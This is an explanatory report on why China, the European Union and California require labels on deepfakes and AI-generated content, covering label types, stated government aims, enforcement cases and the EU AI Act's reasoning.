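# Why governments require labels on deepfakes and AI-generated content: the reasons given in China, the European Union and the United States

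## What is an AI label, and what reasons do governments give for requiring one?

An AI label is any notice or mark showing that artificial intelligence made or altered a piece of content. It can be a line of text in the corner of a picture or a string of characters in the file that only a program will read. China, the European Union and several American states now require such labels on some content. Much of the public argument is about deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that AI has made or altered and that falsely appear authentic, but some of the rules cover much more than deepfakes.

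These duties are recent. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), of the National University of Singapore, coded 409 laws, bills and policies on false or harmful online information from 1995 to 2025. Rules that require labels, watermarks or disclosure for AI content, or checks on users' identity, made up about 4% of the binding ones, and governments adopted almost all of these rules after 2023. Of the 409 instruments, 70% include fines and 59% include prison terms. Labelling is a gentler tool, which Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, describes as a compromise that keeps synthetic media legal but requires certain people to disclose them. This leaves room for free expression, art and innovation while giving some protection against deception. How much a label protects people, and which people it protects, depends on its purpose.

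### One picture and its labels

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a flooded railway station that looks like a press photograph. The picture is 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, and the flood it shows never happened.

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear. China's binding technical standard, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, specifies its form in detail. The picture needs text at an edge or corner that mentions both AI and generation or synthesis. The characters must be at least 45 pixels tall here, which is 5% of the picture's shortest side. A sound recording may instead carry the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short). The notice tells viewers how the picture was made but not whether it misleads, and a harmless picture would carry the same notice. *Unspectacular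 Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media feeds, distinguishes process-based labels, which describe how someone produced the content, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. The Chinese, European and Californian duties all concern process.

A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can read and people usually do not notice. In China it goes into the metadata, the descriptive information in a file's header, under the name "AIGC". For the flood picture, the company behind the generator would enter the value 1, meaning that AI generated the content, followed by its own name or code and a number unique to this picture. A mark can also be a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture's pixels. The Chinese standard allows watermarks but does not require them. A screenshot is a new file with a new header, so it loses the metadata, but a good watermark may survive. The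 visible text in the corner also survives unless somebody crops it out.

Provenance data are a record of a file's origin and later changes, attached to the file. The AIGC field is a basic record, since it names the company that generated the picture and the platform that last carried it. A fuller record would also show that the user brightened the sky and cropped the left side. Provenance data can also serve as evidence that content is genuine. For example, a camera can attach a record to a real photograph when it is taken.

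Four parties could add these labels. The provider is the company that offers the AI system. The deployer, a term of EU law, is a person or body that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency. The platform distributes content that others have made. The private user makes the picture and posts it. The provider knows that the picture is artificial but cannot foresee its use, while the platform sees the use but must often guess how the picture was made. The user knows both how it was made and how it will be used, but may want to deceive people.

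The three jurisdictions place labeling duties on different parties. In the EU, the provider adds the machine-readable mark and the deployer adds the visible label. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the AI Act places neither duty on a platform that only hosts the content or on a private individual who posts a deepfake on social media. China's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), place duties on providers, platforms and users. California's rules apply first to large providers, which must build in a hidden mark and, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), need only offer a visible one as an option.

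### Six reasons and what each depends on

Officials usually give more than one reason. In a February 2026 article, Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), named disinformation, deepfake fraud, the loss of public trust, and threats to social stability and national security. The article is available in English as Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The European Commission lists impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, and also cites personal autonomy. The official statements give six reasons when sorted by what the label has to accomplish. Each reason depends on a chain of events, and these chains have little in common.

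**Public order.** The Chinese government cites social stability, meaning the absence of disorder, including unrest that grows out of rumours or political challenge. It fears that the flood picture will spread, people will conclude that officials are hiding a disaster, and panic or protest will follow. Readers who see a label might disbelieve the picture and not share it. Software might also detect the label, allowing the platform or the authorities to slow the picture's spread or remove it. Somebody would then have to decide which pictures threaten order, and the label doesn't help with that decision. Abbas and colleagues found terms such as "public order" and "disturbance" in 91 laws by 2025, and they warn that governments use the idea to justify rules that suppress rights.

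**Truthful elections and news.** The harm here is false belief, whether or not it leads to unrest. Several things must happen for a label to prevent this harm when a faked recording of a candidate reaches voters who would otherwise believe it. The maker must label the recording, or someone else must do so against the maker's wishes, and the label must appear as soon as the recording does. Voters must then trust the recording less and vote as they would have without it. They must also not assume that unlabeled content is genuine. That assumption, called implied authenticity, would make unlabeled fakes more believable. Even when all this happens, labels address only part of the problem, because a real photograph of an old flood with a false date needs no AI label anywhere.

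**Fraud prevention.** Labels can deter intentional AI fraud, according to *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If a caller clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money, a label protects him only if the cloning service puts a mark into the sound, the mark survives the telephone line, and his phone detects it and warns him before he pays. The caller wants each step to fail and can look for a cloning service that adds no mark. Requiring the caller to disclose the fake would do little, so fraud prevention depends almost entirely on providers adding marks and on few tools escaping the rule.

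**Protection from manipulation.** The concern is that an AI system can manipulate people, even with true statements, by fitting its arguments to one person's weaknesses or by producing so many that they crowd out everything else. A label helps if readers learn from it that a message comes from AI, become more guarded, and so find the message less persuasive. But a reader who takes in the label may still find the argument convincing on its merits, in which case the label has informed the reader but not protected them.

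**User awareness.** People may have an interest in knowing what they are looking at, whether or not it causes harm. For a label to serve that interest, someone has to apply it, and the viewer has to see it, understand it and act on it. Sekwenz likewise argues that a label's value depends on whether users notice it, understand it and interpret it properly. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed in only about 41% of cases (0.8⁴).

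A more modest version of this reason is that labels should help viewers understand what they are seeing and leave them to decide what to do next. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a study of persuasion, treats helping people make informed choices as a separate function of labels, which its experiment did not test. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platforms under EU law, cites user research in which people generally valued AI labels and wanted them on all AI content on social media. People may want labels without using them, but on the modest version that demand may be reason enough to require them.

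**Traceability** is the ability to find out from a piece of content which service, and possibly which user, made it. The generator writes its name and a number into the file, and this mark survives copying. An investigator reads the mark and goes to the company, which still has a record linking the number to an account, and the account leads to a person. Viewers play no part in this process. Yu says China's system can be used to find out "who generated it", and mentions uses in copyright disputes, in detecting forged evidence and against refund fraud on shopping sites. The AIGC field names companies but not users, so identifying a user depends on the company's logs. People who expect investigators to find them may also post less, which serves public order but harms anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous.

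The design of a labelling rule gives some indication of what a government wants it to achieve. Visible labels are not needed if the only aim is to trace content, nor is a serial number in the file if the only aim is to make people aware that the content is AI-generated.

### How to tell what a labelling law is for

Preambles, official guidance and speeches contain a law's stated aims. These are the natural place to begin, but they are also the easiest evidence for a government to supply, because drafters lose nothing by adding another aim. In a single paragraph, the European Commission covers fraud, human dignity, privacy, intellectual property and the credibility of the media, and almost any rule would address at least one of them. China's Measures open with the healthy development of AI, citizens' rights and the public interest. As a bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency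 Act* (2024) had the heading "relating to consumer protection", which is compatible with at least four of the six reasons. Officials can also leave an aim out. Stated aims are also not evidence of what happens afterwards, so Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance or of benefit to society.

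A law's scope and exceptions are better evidence of what legislators wanted, because someone usually had to give something up for them. The EU excuses private individuals from labelling, which it would be unlikely to do if its main worry were anonymous hoaxers. In China, a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it, but the provider must tell the user of the duty to label and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Legislators who cared only about viewers would not need those logs.

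Who enforces the rule is also evidence of a government's reasons. The EU relies mainly on market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet legal requirements. China's enforcers include the internet, telecommunications and broadcasting regulators and also the police. The last kind of evidence is who gets punished. EU fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover apply to providers and deployers that fail to disclose. If a state detains the person who posted a rumour, rather than fining a company for a missing label, its concern is more likely the rumour than the label.

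None of this proves a law's purpose. An exception may only reflect cost or lobbying. China, for example, does not require platforms to detect AI content, which Yu attributes to their limited technical ability. A legislature may choose an agency to enforce a law only because that agency already exists. Abbas and colleagues add that enforcement can differ substantially from the text of a law. An inference about purpose is strongest where the aims, exceptions, enforcers and penalties all fit the same reason. Where they do not, the penalties probably deserve more weight than the preamble.

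### Why some deepfakes meet a ban instead

Labels can only help where the harm comes from a mistake about what is real. A sexual deepfake made without a person's consent harms that person even if every viewer knows it is fake, and a label does not undo the humiliation or the loss of control over one's own body. Governments therefore prohibit such material. According to Abbas and colleagues, most laws aimed at sexual images of children use criminal law. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The European Commission states that labelling does not make such material, or misleading advertising, lawful.

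Platforms also remove content, and in the EU they must report their moderation decisions to a public database. Sekwenz counted about 130 million reports of removals and 1.4 million reports of labels there under the heading "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Reports are not the same as separate items, and the figures do not show that a platform removed anything because it was synthetic. But they suggest that labelling is a small part of what platforms report doing with such content.

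### The main rules by date

- **19 October 2022, European Union:** date of the Digital Services Act, which names prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.
- **10 January 2023, China:** the Deep Synthesis Provisions take effect, as ocpl notes in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for generating or editing text, images, sound or video by algorithm.
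- **1 August 2024, European Union:** the AI Act enters into force.
- **1 September 2025, China:** the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content and the technical standard take effect.
- **13 October 2025, California:** date of enactment of Assembly Bill 853, which amends the AI Transparency Act of 2024, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).
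- **2 August 2026, European Union:** the labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026, California:** the AI Transparency Act becomes operative for large providers.
- **2 December 2026, European Union:** the machine-readable marking duty reaches AI systems already on the market before August, under the timetable in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).
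- **1 January 2027, California:** starting date for large platforms' duty to detect provenance data, in the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853*.
- **1 January 2028, California:** starting date for the duty on makers of new cameras and other recording devices to offer a hidden mark.

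## Why does China require labels, and what does it punish?

Chinese rules have required labels on synthetic video and sound since 2019. The Deep Synthesis Provisions of 2022 and the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content of 2025 kept that requirement. The CAC publicly gave its reasons each time, citing mostly threats to the state in 2019 and mostly false information and a healthy AI industry in 2025. The rules changed less than the reasons did, and much of what regulators and police have punished since then is something other than a missing label.

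### 2019: threats to the state

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave the official reasons for the 2019 rules on online audio and video services in *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a set of answers to reporters. Online video had 759 million users in China at the time. A CAC official said that these services already spread unlawful content and that deepfakes would increase the danger. People might use deepfakes to endanger national security, undermine social stability, disrupt social order or infringe the rights of others. The official summed this up as a risk to political, national and public security. In Chinese official usage, political security means above all the security of Communist Party rule.

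Under these rules, anyone who used deep learning or virtual reality to make or spread "non-genuine" audio or video had to label it prominently. Nobody could use the technology for false news. Services had to check their users' real identities, install tools to detect unlawful and synthetic recordings, and refute rumours. A company also needed a security assessment before it used new technology to launch an audio or video service with "media attributes" or a "social mobilisation function". The official did not mention fraud, and the assessment requirement suggests that the government was concerned about mobilisation as well as falsehood, because a service can mobilise people with true information as easily as with false.

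### 2022: fraud and defamation join the list

The CAC published a draft of the Deep Synthesis Provisions in January 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) provides an English translation and reproduces the CAC's explanation in Chinese. The CAC began its explanation by citing the Communist Party leadership's instructions, which called for a "clear and bright" internet and for rules on deepfakes. It then said that criminals were using the technology to defame people and to impersonate them for fraud, which hurt ordinary people's interests and "even" endangered national security and social stability. Harm to individuals now came before danger to the state, the reverse of the order in 2019.

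The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), is more openly political than that explanation. Its stated purposes in Article 1 are to promote "core socialist values" (the Party's official list of civic virtues), to protect national security and the public interest, and to protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 4 requires providers to keep to the correct political direction, the correct orientation of public opinion and the correct values. Article 6 prohibits using deep synthesis to harm national security, the country's image, the public interest or economic and social order. It also prohibits false news and requires anyone who reposts news made with deep synthesis to take it from a state-recognised news source.

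None of those articles concerns labels, which are covered in Articles 16 and 17. Under Article 16, a provider must mark everything its service generates or edits, in a way that does not interfere with use, and must keep logs. Article 17 requires a visible label only where the output could confuse or mislead the public, as an imitated voice or a swapped face might. This is fairly good evidence that the government cared about deception. Article 16 covers harmless material too, which makes more sense if the government also wanted to keep track of AI content in general.

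The draft prohibited harming "social stability" and required all content to be marked so that providers could identify and trace it. The final articles do not mention social stability or tracing, but the CAC probably largely kept both aims. Article 16 still requires the logs, and Article 9 requires a provider to check a user's identity, for example against a phone number or identity card, before letting that user publish. Global Times reported in December 2022 that the CAC still described deepfakes as harmful to national security, social stability, reputations and victims of fraud. The CAC also gave the healthy development of the industry as an aim.

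The final Provisions also dropped two rules from the draft. Under the draft, a provider that found unlabelled content had to stop transmitting it until it was labelled, and a provider that refused to correct a breach of the labelling articles could be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The final Provisions set no penalty of their own for a missing label. They refer instead to penalties in other laws, including police penalties for breaches of public security and prosecution for crimes.

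### 2025: false information and a growing industry

Explaining the 2025 Measures to reporters, the CAC said that AI had made it easy to produce large amounts of content, and that false information was spreading faster as a result. It said labels would help users recognise such information, improve security "at reasonable costs" and speed up the use of AI for conversation, writing and design. Article 1 of the Measures mentions neither national security nor socialist values. *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, from Geopolitechs, contains the full text and the CAC's answers.

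The older aims still apply in law. The Measures detail how to carry out Articles 16 and 17 of the 2022 Provisions, and they cite those Provisions as part of their legal basis. The CAC described the Measures as a refinement of existing duties. Rules on where to put a label also have less reason to mention socialist values than rules on what people may publish. In February 2026 Yu Yonghe, the CAC bureau head, again gave social stability and national security as reasons for labelling.

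The government's interest in the technology has changed since 2019, when officials discussed deepfakes mainly as a risk. By December 2025, 602 million people in China were using generative AI, an increase of 141.7% in a year, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). That same month, People's Daily Online (2025), the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI and deep synthesis as drivers of economic development before discussing disinformation. A government that wants people to use AI has a reason to prefer labels to restrictions. China's government seems to have added this aim of encouraging AI use while keeping its earlier ones.

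### What the Measures reveal

The CAC told reporters that the Measures address which content AI has generated, who generated it and where it was generated. Someone who sees a striking picture mostly wants to know whether AI made it, while who made it, and with which service, matters more to regulators, police and people who want to sue.

The platform's duties under Article 6 serve both. Suppose that somebody posts the AI picture of a flooded railway station on a Chinese platform. The platform has to check it in stages:

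- If the file's metadata identify the picture as AI-generated, the platform must tell the public that it **is** AI-generated.
- If the metadata contain no such mark but the user declares the picture to be AI-generated, the platform must tell the public that it **may be**.
- If there is no mark and no declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must tell the public that the picture is **suspected** to be AI-generated.

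If the platform finds nothing, the picture goes out without a label. The three levels of certainty make sense for viewers because the platform does not have to claim more than it knows. At each level, the platform must also write its own name or code and a new number into the file. A screenshot of the flood picture has lost the name of the company that generated it, but once a platform has labelled the screenshot, investigators can trace it to that platform and then to the account that posted it. This helps when the picture moves to a second platform, which has no other record of where it came from, because investigators who cannot find the person who made the picture may still find somebody who spread it.

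Article 9 allows a provider to give users a copy without a visible label if they ask for one. The provider must then keep logs that include information about the recipient. According to the CAC, the user must still declare the content and add a visible label before publishing it. This is a reasonable concession to designers and film-makers, because nobody needs a warning about a draft that only its maker sees. But the exception covers only the visible label, and nothing in the Measures allows the provider to leave out the machine-readable mark. The exception therefore delays the notice to the public without taking any information away from the authorities.

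Under Article 12, companies must submit documents about their labelling when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. They must also improve the sharing of label information to help fight crime. The Measures do not specify who may receive this information or under what conditions. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was one of the four bodies that issued the Measures.

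Critics say that China's labels are partly a tracing system, and Chinese officials have openly written the same. Geopolitechs cites an article by Zhang Zhen, an engineer at China's national computer emergency response centre, who describes the goal as AI that is "auditable, supervised, and traceable". Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, wrote that countries were moving from reviewing content after publication to controlling risks when AI generates it.

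However, the tracing system relies on metadata, which are easy to lose, and the CAC knowingly accepted this weakness. It made watermarks in images, sound and video, and hidden marks in text, optional, explaining that they were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. It chose cheaper methods instead (written symbols, patterns of sound and entries in metadata) and gave companies about six months to prepare. The government therefore gave up some ability to trace content and some protection for viewers, both of which it wanted. This is the best evidence that it took the preamble's aim of promoting the industry seriously. The evidence is not conclusive, because if watermarks really were unreliable, requiring them would have achieved little.

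### The fakes that made the case for labels

Geopolitechs recounts three incidents from the months before the Measures came out, and each of them involves a different kind of harm.

After an earthquake struck Shigatse in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble spread widely online. Labels suit this case better than the other two. People presumably shared the picture because they believed it was real, and a label would have told them it wasn't. False pictures of a disaster can also compete with real appeals for help, so concerns about public order and false belief both support labels here.

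The second incident began on 10 March 2025, when a man named Xu used an app's AI writing function to produce an article about a star who had supposedly lost his fortune gambling abroad. The story spread as news that a top male celebrity had lost one to two billion yuan in Macau. Many people guessed that it meant the singer Jay Chou, and his management company issued a denial the next day. On 14 March, the day the CAC published the Measures, the police announced that they had found Xu. Because the rumour had seriously disrupted public order, he received eight days of administrative detention, which Chinese police can impose without a criminal trial.

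Xu was detained for the rumour itself. The harm didn't depend much on AI, since anyone could have typed a story like this by hand. The police identified him within four days, almost six months before China's Measures took effect, so they could evidently trace a rumour without the new labels. The Measures do cover text, though, and a label on Xu's article might have made some readers more doubtful.

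The third case concerns Lei Jun, the chief executive of the electronics company Xiaomi. During the National Day holiday in October 2024, users posted videos in which a cloned version of Lei's voice complained about traffic jams, the holiday calendar and computer games, sometimes with vulgar insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views. At the National People's Congress in 2025, Lei said that the abuse of face-swapping and voice imitation had become a major area of illegal infringement. A label would have shown listeners that Lei never said these things, but it would not have addressed the complaint that strangers were using his voice without permission.

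### What the authorities punish

The CAC announced its first large set of penalties under the new rules in February 2026. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, reported that the penalized accounts had failed to label AI material. But TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) lists the violations as fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and maliciously invented incidents. A headline in the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) combines the two, describing action against false information without AI labels. None of these reports gives an example of someone losing an account over a harmless unlabeled picture.

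In April 2026 the CAC began a larger campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase dealt mainly with AI products and services, and Xinhua reported its results in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The second phase dealt with content, and Xinhua reported its results in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Between the two reports, the CAC also announced penalties under a separate rule on labels for short videos, which Xinhua covered in *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026).

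| Reported | Action | Accounts penalised | Content removed | Role of missing labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI falsehoods | 13,421 | over 543,000 items | Combined with false content | TechNode |
| 6 July 2026 | AI misuse campaign, first phase | over 26,000 | over 6 million items | One of several targets, without a separate count | Xinhua |
| 10 July 2026 | Short-video labelling | over 21,000 | over 241,000 videos | The legal basis, but for labels of all kinds | Xinhua |
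| 2 September 2026 | AI misuse campaign, second phase | over 49,000 | over 5.61 million items | Absent from the published cases | Xinhua |

In the first phase, poor labelling was one of four problems that the CAC named. The others were unregistered AI models, weak safety filters, and data poisoning, which means planting false material where AI models will absorb it. The authorities also acted against more than 14,000 AI products. Jiangsu province invited the public to report missing labels, and Huawei added a labelling check to its app store review. But the CAC did not publish how many of the six million items or 26,000 accounts were labelling cases.

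The second phase is more informative, because the CAC published seven groups of cases. Accounts in one group had used AI to fake disaster and rescue scenes, invent news and falsely advertise goods with digital humans, misleading old people and causing panic. Accounts in another had swapped faces or cloned voices to impersonate public figures and make money. These are deceptions, and a label could in principle have reduced the harm. Other accounts had posted violent and grotesque videos, or videos showing children as pregnant or fighting. Some had promoted software that runs fake accounts automatically, and several AI services had offered sexual content. The CAC also punished accounts for rewriting *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, two classic Chinese novels, with sensational plots and altered characters. Hardly anyone would mistake a rewritten *Journey to the West*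 for a real event, so a label would not have cured the offence. The CAC did not describe the offence as a missing label in any of the seven groups.

Labelling was part of what companies had to do. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen improved their compliance with the labelling rules during the campaign. Large platforms also expanded their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. These databases help platforms find fakes even when they are unlabelled, which suggests that the authorities do not expect people who set out to deceive to label their work.

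#### Labels for content that has nothing to do with AI

The short-video rule shows that the government's interest in labelling extends well beyond AI. Since May 2026, anyone who posts a short video in China has had to choose one of six options: fictional performance, AI-generated content, marketing, repost, personal opinion or no label needed (CCTV News, *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026). CCTV News, the state broadcaster, said the rule was meant to make the source of every item traceable and somebody answerable for it. When its reporters tested 12 platforms, JD.com and Baidu's content service still let users post without choosing.

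All the cases the CAC published in July involved people acting out invented stories and passing them off as real. One account asked for donations for an invented sick child. Others showed a single father delivering takeaway meals with his child, or couples quarrelling over the bride price. The CAC objected that the quarrels aggravated social anxiety. It also penalised accounts for inventing good deeds, such as a Bentley owner rescuing an abandoned bride and groom, because they had won the public's affection with false "positive energy". None of these descriptions mentions AI.

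During the same two months, platforms corrected or added labels on short videos about 1.275 million times, or roughly five times for each video they removed. The usual consequence of a wrong or missing label therefore seems to be a new label. The accounts that the CAC closed or silenced had also told an emotional lie. The official case for this rule does include the user's interest in knowing what is real. Zhang (2026), a state-media commentator, defended the rule in *标签“亮身份” 治理“见实效* as a protection of the public's right to know and described it as an extension of the 2022 and 2025 rules. CCTV News's emphasis on responsibility fits the penalties somewhat better, though.

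#### Police and courts

Police cases are usually about rumours. In August 2026 the cybersecurity arm of the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of rumours about companies. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes several that involved AI. A man in Henan province made a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. Another, in Guangxi, made fake crash videos involving a branded car and the head of a company to attract followers. The police said the rumours had damaged companies' reputations and worried their customers. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

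A third man, in Jiangsu, instead claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. No labelling duty could have applied to that claim, because the video was real. He also claimed that a self-driving vehicle had hit a street cleaner. All three men told a false story about a business. Article 6 of the 2022 Provisions prohibits using deep synthesis to disrupt the economic order, so protecting companies' reputations fits within the Chinese rules, although officials rarely give it as a reason for labels. In December 2025 the CAC and the securities regulator also closed or penalised accounts for invented policies and illegal stock tips, according to Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025).

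In a March 2026 decision that China Daily reported in July, a Beijing court gave the missing label a clearer legal role. A user had made AI videos about a livestreaming host who had died, falsely claiming that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been under pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation and won. The court held that people must check whether AI-generated content is true before they publish it, and that the defendant had broken existing rules by failing to label the videos and cite sources. The defendant had to apologise and pay compensation.

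In this case the missing label counted against the defendant, but the agency sued over a different injury. Wu Jiao, the presiding judge, said that nobody can use AI as an excuse to avoid responsibility for the truth and legality of what they publish. By that reasoning, the defendant would probably have lost even with a label. Li Ya, a lawyer, told China Daily that labelling is a key step towards a full chain of accountability, which fairly describes how the court used it.

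The CAC publishes these cases as warnings, so they show which conduct the government wants to deter and may not be typical of the millions of items behind the totals. Routine labelling faults may also go unreported because platforms correct them in seconds. Still, if a missing label alone often led to serious punishment, the CAC would have good reason to publish such a case, since users would then label more carefully.

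### Social stability or false information?

In an early critique, *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, Hine and Floridi (2022) argued that the draft Deep Synthesis Provisions gave platforms more responsibility for preserving social stability and might restrict online freedoms. They read the draft as a sign that the Communist Party was prepared to protect itself against the particular threats of new technologies.

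Chinese scholars describe the purpose of the Measures differently. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law who has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, says the Measures should reduce the spread of false and harmful information as far as possible without spoiling the user's experience, and make it possible to trace content. Wu Shenkuo, of Beijing Normal University, expects labels to help audiences tell true from false. Wu also values that the rules give duties to developers, users and platforms, so that somebody is responsible at every stage.

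The two readings overlap more than they seem to. Zhang Linghan openly mentions tracing, and she speaks of "harmful" information as well as false information. Hine and Floridi can accept that deepfakes deceive people and ruin reputations. The two sides disagree about what matters most. The Chinese scholars see tracing as a way to hold liars responsible. Anyone worried about online freedom will ask what else the state can do with tracing, and who decides which information is harmful.

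Several facts support the Chinese scholars' account. Hine and Floridi were writing about a draft, and the final version limited the visible label to content that could mislead people. The government did not require watermarks, which it might have done if tracing had been its main priority. The published cases are mostly about hoaxes, impersonation, cruelty involving children and lies told for money, which many governments want to reduce. None of the cases is about criticism of officials, but this is weak evidence because a government has little reason to publicise the political speech it suppresses.

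The evidence on the other side seems stronger. The 2022 Provisions, on which the 2025 labels are still based, require "correct" political direction. Providers must know who their publishing users are, review what those users enter and what the system produces, and report false information to the authorities. The CAC, which administers the labels, also decides what content platforms must remove. In the Macau case, Xu had not criticised the government or, as far as the police reported, cheated anyone, but was still detained for eight days because a made-up story about a celebrity's gambling losses was judged a threat to public order. People who know this, and who know that the picture they are about to post carries a number that could help trace it to them, have a reason to keep quiet about other subjects too.

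One way to decide between the readings is to look at how the authorities treat correctly labelled AI content that they dislike. If the rules are meant to prevent deception, a labelled picture of an imaginary flood should be safe, because it no longer misleads anyone, but the Measures do not guarantee this. The CAC's notices do not record how many of the removed items had labels. However, the accounts that rewrote *Journey to the West* were not punished for deceiving anyone, and labels probably would not have kept their videos online.

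## Why does the European Union require labels?

China's labels can help the authorities find whoever made a picture, but European law does not give labels this role. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission told companies that a mark should show how content was made, not who made it, and that they should not process information about the creator for this purpose. EU officials also rarely cite public order as a reason for labels. They give the other four reasons (truthful elections and news, fraud prevention, protection from manipulation, and user awareness), and have added arguments since the Commission first proposed the rules in April 2021.

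### 2021: impersonation and manipulation

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) required a notice in three situations: when people talk to a chatbot, when a system reads their emotions or sorts them into categories by their bodily features, and when they see or hear a deepfake. The Commission wrote that such systems pose "specific risks of manipulation" and that a notice lets people "make informed choices or step back from a given situation". For example, someone who learns that an adviser on the telephone is a machine can hang up. The Commission also mentioned impersonation and deception in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* shows. Orssich summed up the whole category as "impersonation" in slides on the proposal from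 June 2021, with bots as the example.

Informed choice was therefore part of the Commission's case from the start, but mostly as a way to protect people from being tricked or steered. In explaining these duties, the Commission did not argue that people have an interest in knowing when AI is involved even if nobody is misleading them.

The proposal also had a commercial purpose. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission relied mainly on the power to harmonise the single market. It called the proper functioning of that market its "primary objective" and warned that differing national rules would fragment it. Like Chinese officials in 2025, it also hoped that people would use AI more if they trusted it. These aims explain why the EU's labelling rules resemble its rules for toys and machinery, though not why labels are needed. Both sets of rules place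 duties on whoever puts a product on the market, and market surveillance authorities carry out inspections.

### What the final Act added

| | Proposal of April 2021 | AI Act of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Manipulation, impersonation, deception | Also misinformation, fraud, consumer deception and harm to elections |
| Machine-readable marks | No duty | Duty on providers |
| AI-written text | No duty to label | Duty for text on matters of public interest, except edited text |
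| Art, satire and other free expression | Exception from the deepfake label | Lighter label for evident art and satire |

Legislators kept the 2021 sentence on impersonation and deception nearly word for word, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132* shows, but they added a new recital after it. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 133*, AI systems can produce large amounts of content that people find harder and harder to tell from the real thing. The recital lists the risks as "misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception". In 2021 the Commission had mainly worried that a machine or a fake might fool the person facing it. The final Act also reflects a worry that large amounts of such content could weaken trust in all information.

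According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 136*, labels and marks should help the largest platforms meet their duty under the Digital Services Act to deal with risks to democratic processes, public debate and elections.

Two events between the drafts probably explain much of the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, and ordinary people were soon generating text and pictures every day. A rule on deepfakes and bots no longer covered the most common uses of the technology. The Digital Services Act, which was also still a proposal in April 2021, became law in October 2022, so the negotiators could link AI labels to election duties that had not existed when the Commission wrote its first draft.

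### Does the Commission rank its reasons?

Paragraph 9 of the 2026 guidelines combines these purposes. The European Commission begins with risks such as impersonation, fraud and harm to democracy, then writes that people who know about the AI origin of content can take informed decisions, and ends with fundamental rights. It does not rank the three, but the order may suggest that reducing risks matters most. The wording may suggest this too, because the Commission calls the reduction of risks the "purpose" and treats knowledge as something that helps. But its public summary, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, comes closer to asserting a right to know: "People should know when they are interacting with AI".

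The European Commission's handling of unclear cases is better evidence of why the EU requires labels than either text. Source code and messages that only machines read need no mark, because the purpose of helping people recognise AI content is to address deception and manipulation. Under the Act, a deepfake must resemble "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. The Commission interprets this to include anything that could plausibly exist, because invented but realistic content can mislead people just as well. An invented woman in an invented street can therefore count as a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. A deepfake that is both creative and informative needs the full label, because the informative side prevails.

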